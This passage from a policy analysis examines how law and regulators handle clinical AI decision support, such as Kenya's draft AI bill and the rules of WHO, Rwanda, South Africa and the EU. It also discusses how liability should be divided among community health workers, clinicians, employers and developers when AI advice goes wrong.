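The override clause also applies to "critical decisions made by the system". AI Consult comments on clinicians' decisions, so Penda could argue that the clause does not cover it. The clause fits tuberculosis software better because the software's score determines who gets a sputum test. The government would define "critical" in later regulations.

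Deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment or safeguards could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did not take due care would also be guilty, so managers would share some of the blame. But the bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. On a literal reading, which the Senate probably does not intend, a nurse who asks a chatbot on her own phone about a patient would be deploying a high-risk system. She would have to assess its risks first and keep records for five years.

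### WHO, Rwanda, South Africa and the European Union

WHO's guidance on AI in health includes a principle of human autonomy. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes this principle as requiring AI systems to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, and quotes its statement that "the final decision should remain with humans". That wording does not specify which human decides, or whether a lay worker counts as a clinician. It evidently does not require a person to look at every case, since WHO also allows software to replace the X-ray reader in tuberculosis screening. Gitau adds that WHO's guidance asks for systems that clinicians can interpret and act on, citing its 2024 document on large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

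Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) took effect in December 2025. They cover all standalone software that meets the definition of a medical device, whether its model is fixed or continues to learn. Anyone who wants to run a clinical trial of such software must first apply to the regulator, with ethics approval and local insurance for the participants. Agweyu and colleagues made no such application to Kenya's device regulator.

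How Rwanda FDA handles a product depends on the manufacturer's claims about its intended use. A company might avoid review by describing a chatbot as a source of general information, even if community health workers (CHWs) use it to decide on treatment. The guidelines' foreword endorses human oversight, but none of their seven general principles names an overseer or mentions training for users or CHWs.

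South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2025), counts AI decision support and models that predict a patient's deterioration as medical devices. These tools therefore fall within its remit, whereas in Kenya the question of remit went against oversight. The manufacturer is accountable for any risks the AI adds, according to an editorial by Dhai, but SAHPRA has not yet developed formal approval routes for such devices.

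The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### When a worker may not follow correct advice

A health worker's scope of practice is what the law and the health service allow someone in that job to do, and software does not change it. Suppose a language model correctly tells a CHW that a child has pneumonia and needs amoxicillin. If the health ministry has authorised CHWs to treat pneumonia, she can give the drug. If she may only refer patients, she could be acting unlawfully by giving it, even if the child recovers. If she refers the child instead and the family can't reach a clinic, the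 child may die of an illness she had recognised.

Programmes can avoid part of this conflict by matching the software to the worker's authority. Lesotho's app recommended only treatments that its CHWs were allowed to give, and referral for everything else. A language model that can comment on any illness has no such limit unless its instructions set one. Such a limit protects the worker more than it helps a patient who can't travel. Only a ministry can widen what CHWs may do, and it has more reason to consider this if the model is more accurate.

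Workers sometimes exceed their role without software advising them to, as the ASHAs in Andhra Pradesh did when they fetched pills for older patients. If an app recorded each visit, supervisors could see such favours and might feel obliged to stop them.

### Programmes that governments do not run

O'Donovan, Ballard and colleagues surveyed 28 NGOs about community health worker programmes in 18 countries. Miller reports that 61% of the organisations were piloting AI tools, but only one described meaningful integration with a national health system. Governments jointly led 22% of the AI initiatives under way and solely owned none. Another 19% had no government involvement. The percentages fit a total of 27 initiatives, so the 19% would be five. The survey is too small to estimate how common such projects are worldwide.

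Fifty-seven percent of the NGOs rated their own AI capacity as solid, but nearly two thirds judged the health systems they work in to be not ready or only minimally ready. If they are right, many of these tools are used where nobody outside the NGO could investigate a mistake.

Miller does not discuss incident reporting, but the figures imply a problem for it, because a ministry cannot collect reports of harm from a tool it does not know about. If five organisations use the same language model and it gives each of them the same wrong dose once, nobody may notice that the error was repeated. Miller adds that poor results often go unnoticed because organisations judge success by whether a pilot launched, rather than by what happened to patients.

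Asking health workers to report errors would not be enough, because the workers in Kano seldom recorded the errors they noticed. Kenya's bill would create a public register of high-risk systems and an office to investigate complaints. A clinic could at least use the register to find which other organisations to warn, if they had registered their systems.

### Whether the health worker should carry the responsibility

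Leaving responsibility with clinicians helps protect their freedom to disagree with the software, which has only the notes, when they have examined the patient. If Penda or OpenAI had to pay for every bad outcome, either might press clinicians to follow the advice unless a manager approved an exception. Clinical officers would then find it harder to reject the roughly 4% of red alerts that the trial's panel considered unsafe. Gitau supports the principle that clinicians should keep both the decision and accountability for it.

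The objection to this arrangement is that it holds nobody else responsible. Okumu (2026), in *The 3-question test African health AI fails quite often*, asks who answers when an AI tool causes a delayed referral or an incorrect triage. If the answer is only the local clinician, he writes, "the governance is a fiction". He describes a foreign AI scribe that could not follow a mother who switched between Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi slang, and produced a confident transcript that was almost entirely wrong. Okumu recognised the errors because he had heard the mother himself. A colleague who read only the record would have no way to spot them, but would still be responsible for any treatment based on it.

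Full responsibility also assumes that workers can recognise bad advice, and much of the evidence is against this. Kano's health workers followed bad advice almost as often as good. Vota describes a study in Uttar Pradesh in which 12 CHWs said that if an app gave an incorrect diagnosis, they would check it by rerunning the app until it gave the answer they expected. The threat of blame might make such workers more careful, but it can't give them the knowledge to spot an error. It might instead lead them to refer everyone, or to follow the software because "the app told me to" is an easier defence than "I thought the app was wrong".

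Gitau regards liability as unresolved, and notes that even the EU's Act does not settle how to divide it between clinician, developer and institution. It is probably fairest to hold each party liable for what it controls. A clinical officer would answer for how they handled an alert they had seen. The employer would answer for the threshold, the display, the training and the time available, and the developer for faults that the clinic could not reasonably have found. An employer that ranks staff by how many alerts they clear, as Penda did, should also share the blame when someone abandons a correct decision in order to clear an alert.

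This division keeps the clinician's authority to disagree, but it depends on good records of what appeared on the screen, when it appeared and which version of the prompt produced it. It would leave hard cases unresolved, such as a correct alert that a tired clinician dismissed after a dozen useless ones.

### Unpaid community health workers

The case for holding workers responsible is weakest for community health workers. Vota writes that most of them worldwide are volunteers or get stipends that do not cover their costs, and that most are women. With AI tools, they have to enter more data, deal with crashes and find a phone signal. He argues that their distrust of such tools is a reasonable judgement about who benefits, and that more training would not remove it.

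According to Vota, no published study has measured how much time the tools add or save overall. If an app added five minutes to each of ten visits a week, a CHW would spend about 43 extra hours a year on visits, or roughly a full working week. But an app that answers a question on the spot could save her a long walk to ask a supervisor. The Lesotho trials paid CHWs for the extra work.

Records of each decision are also riskier for CHWs than for clinicians with secure jobs. Vota cites a 2024 study in eastern India that found the state used digital health platforms to monitor CHWs. An official could use the log to punish a worker for every piece of advice she rejected, even though the same log could help clear her after a child's death. A programme could reduce this risk by letting only a clinical reviewer see individual overrides, and by telling CHWs so before they start.

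An organisation that gives a volunteer an app chooses the software, its risk threshold and how much training she receives. Holding her responsible for the app's mistakes is therefore hard to justify, particularly if the organisation neither pays nor insures her.
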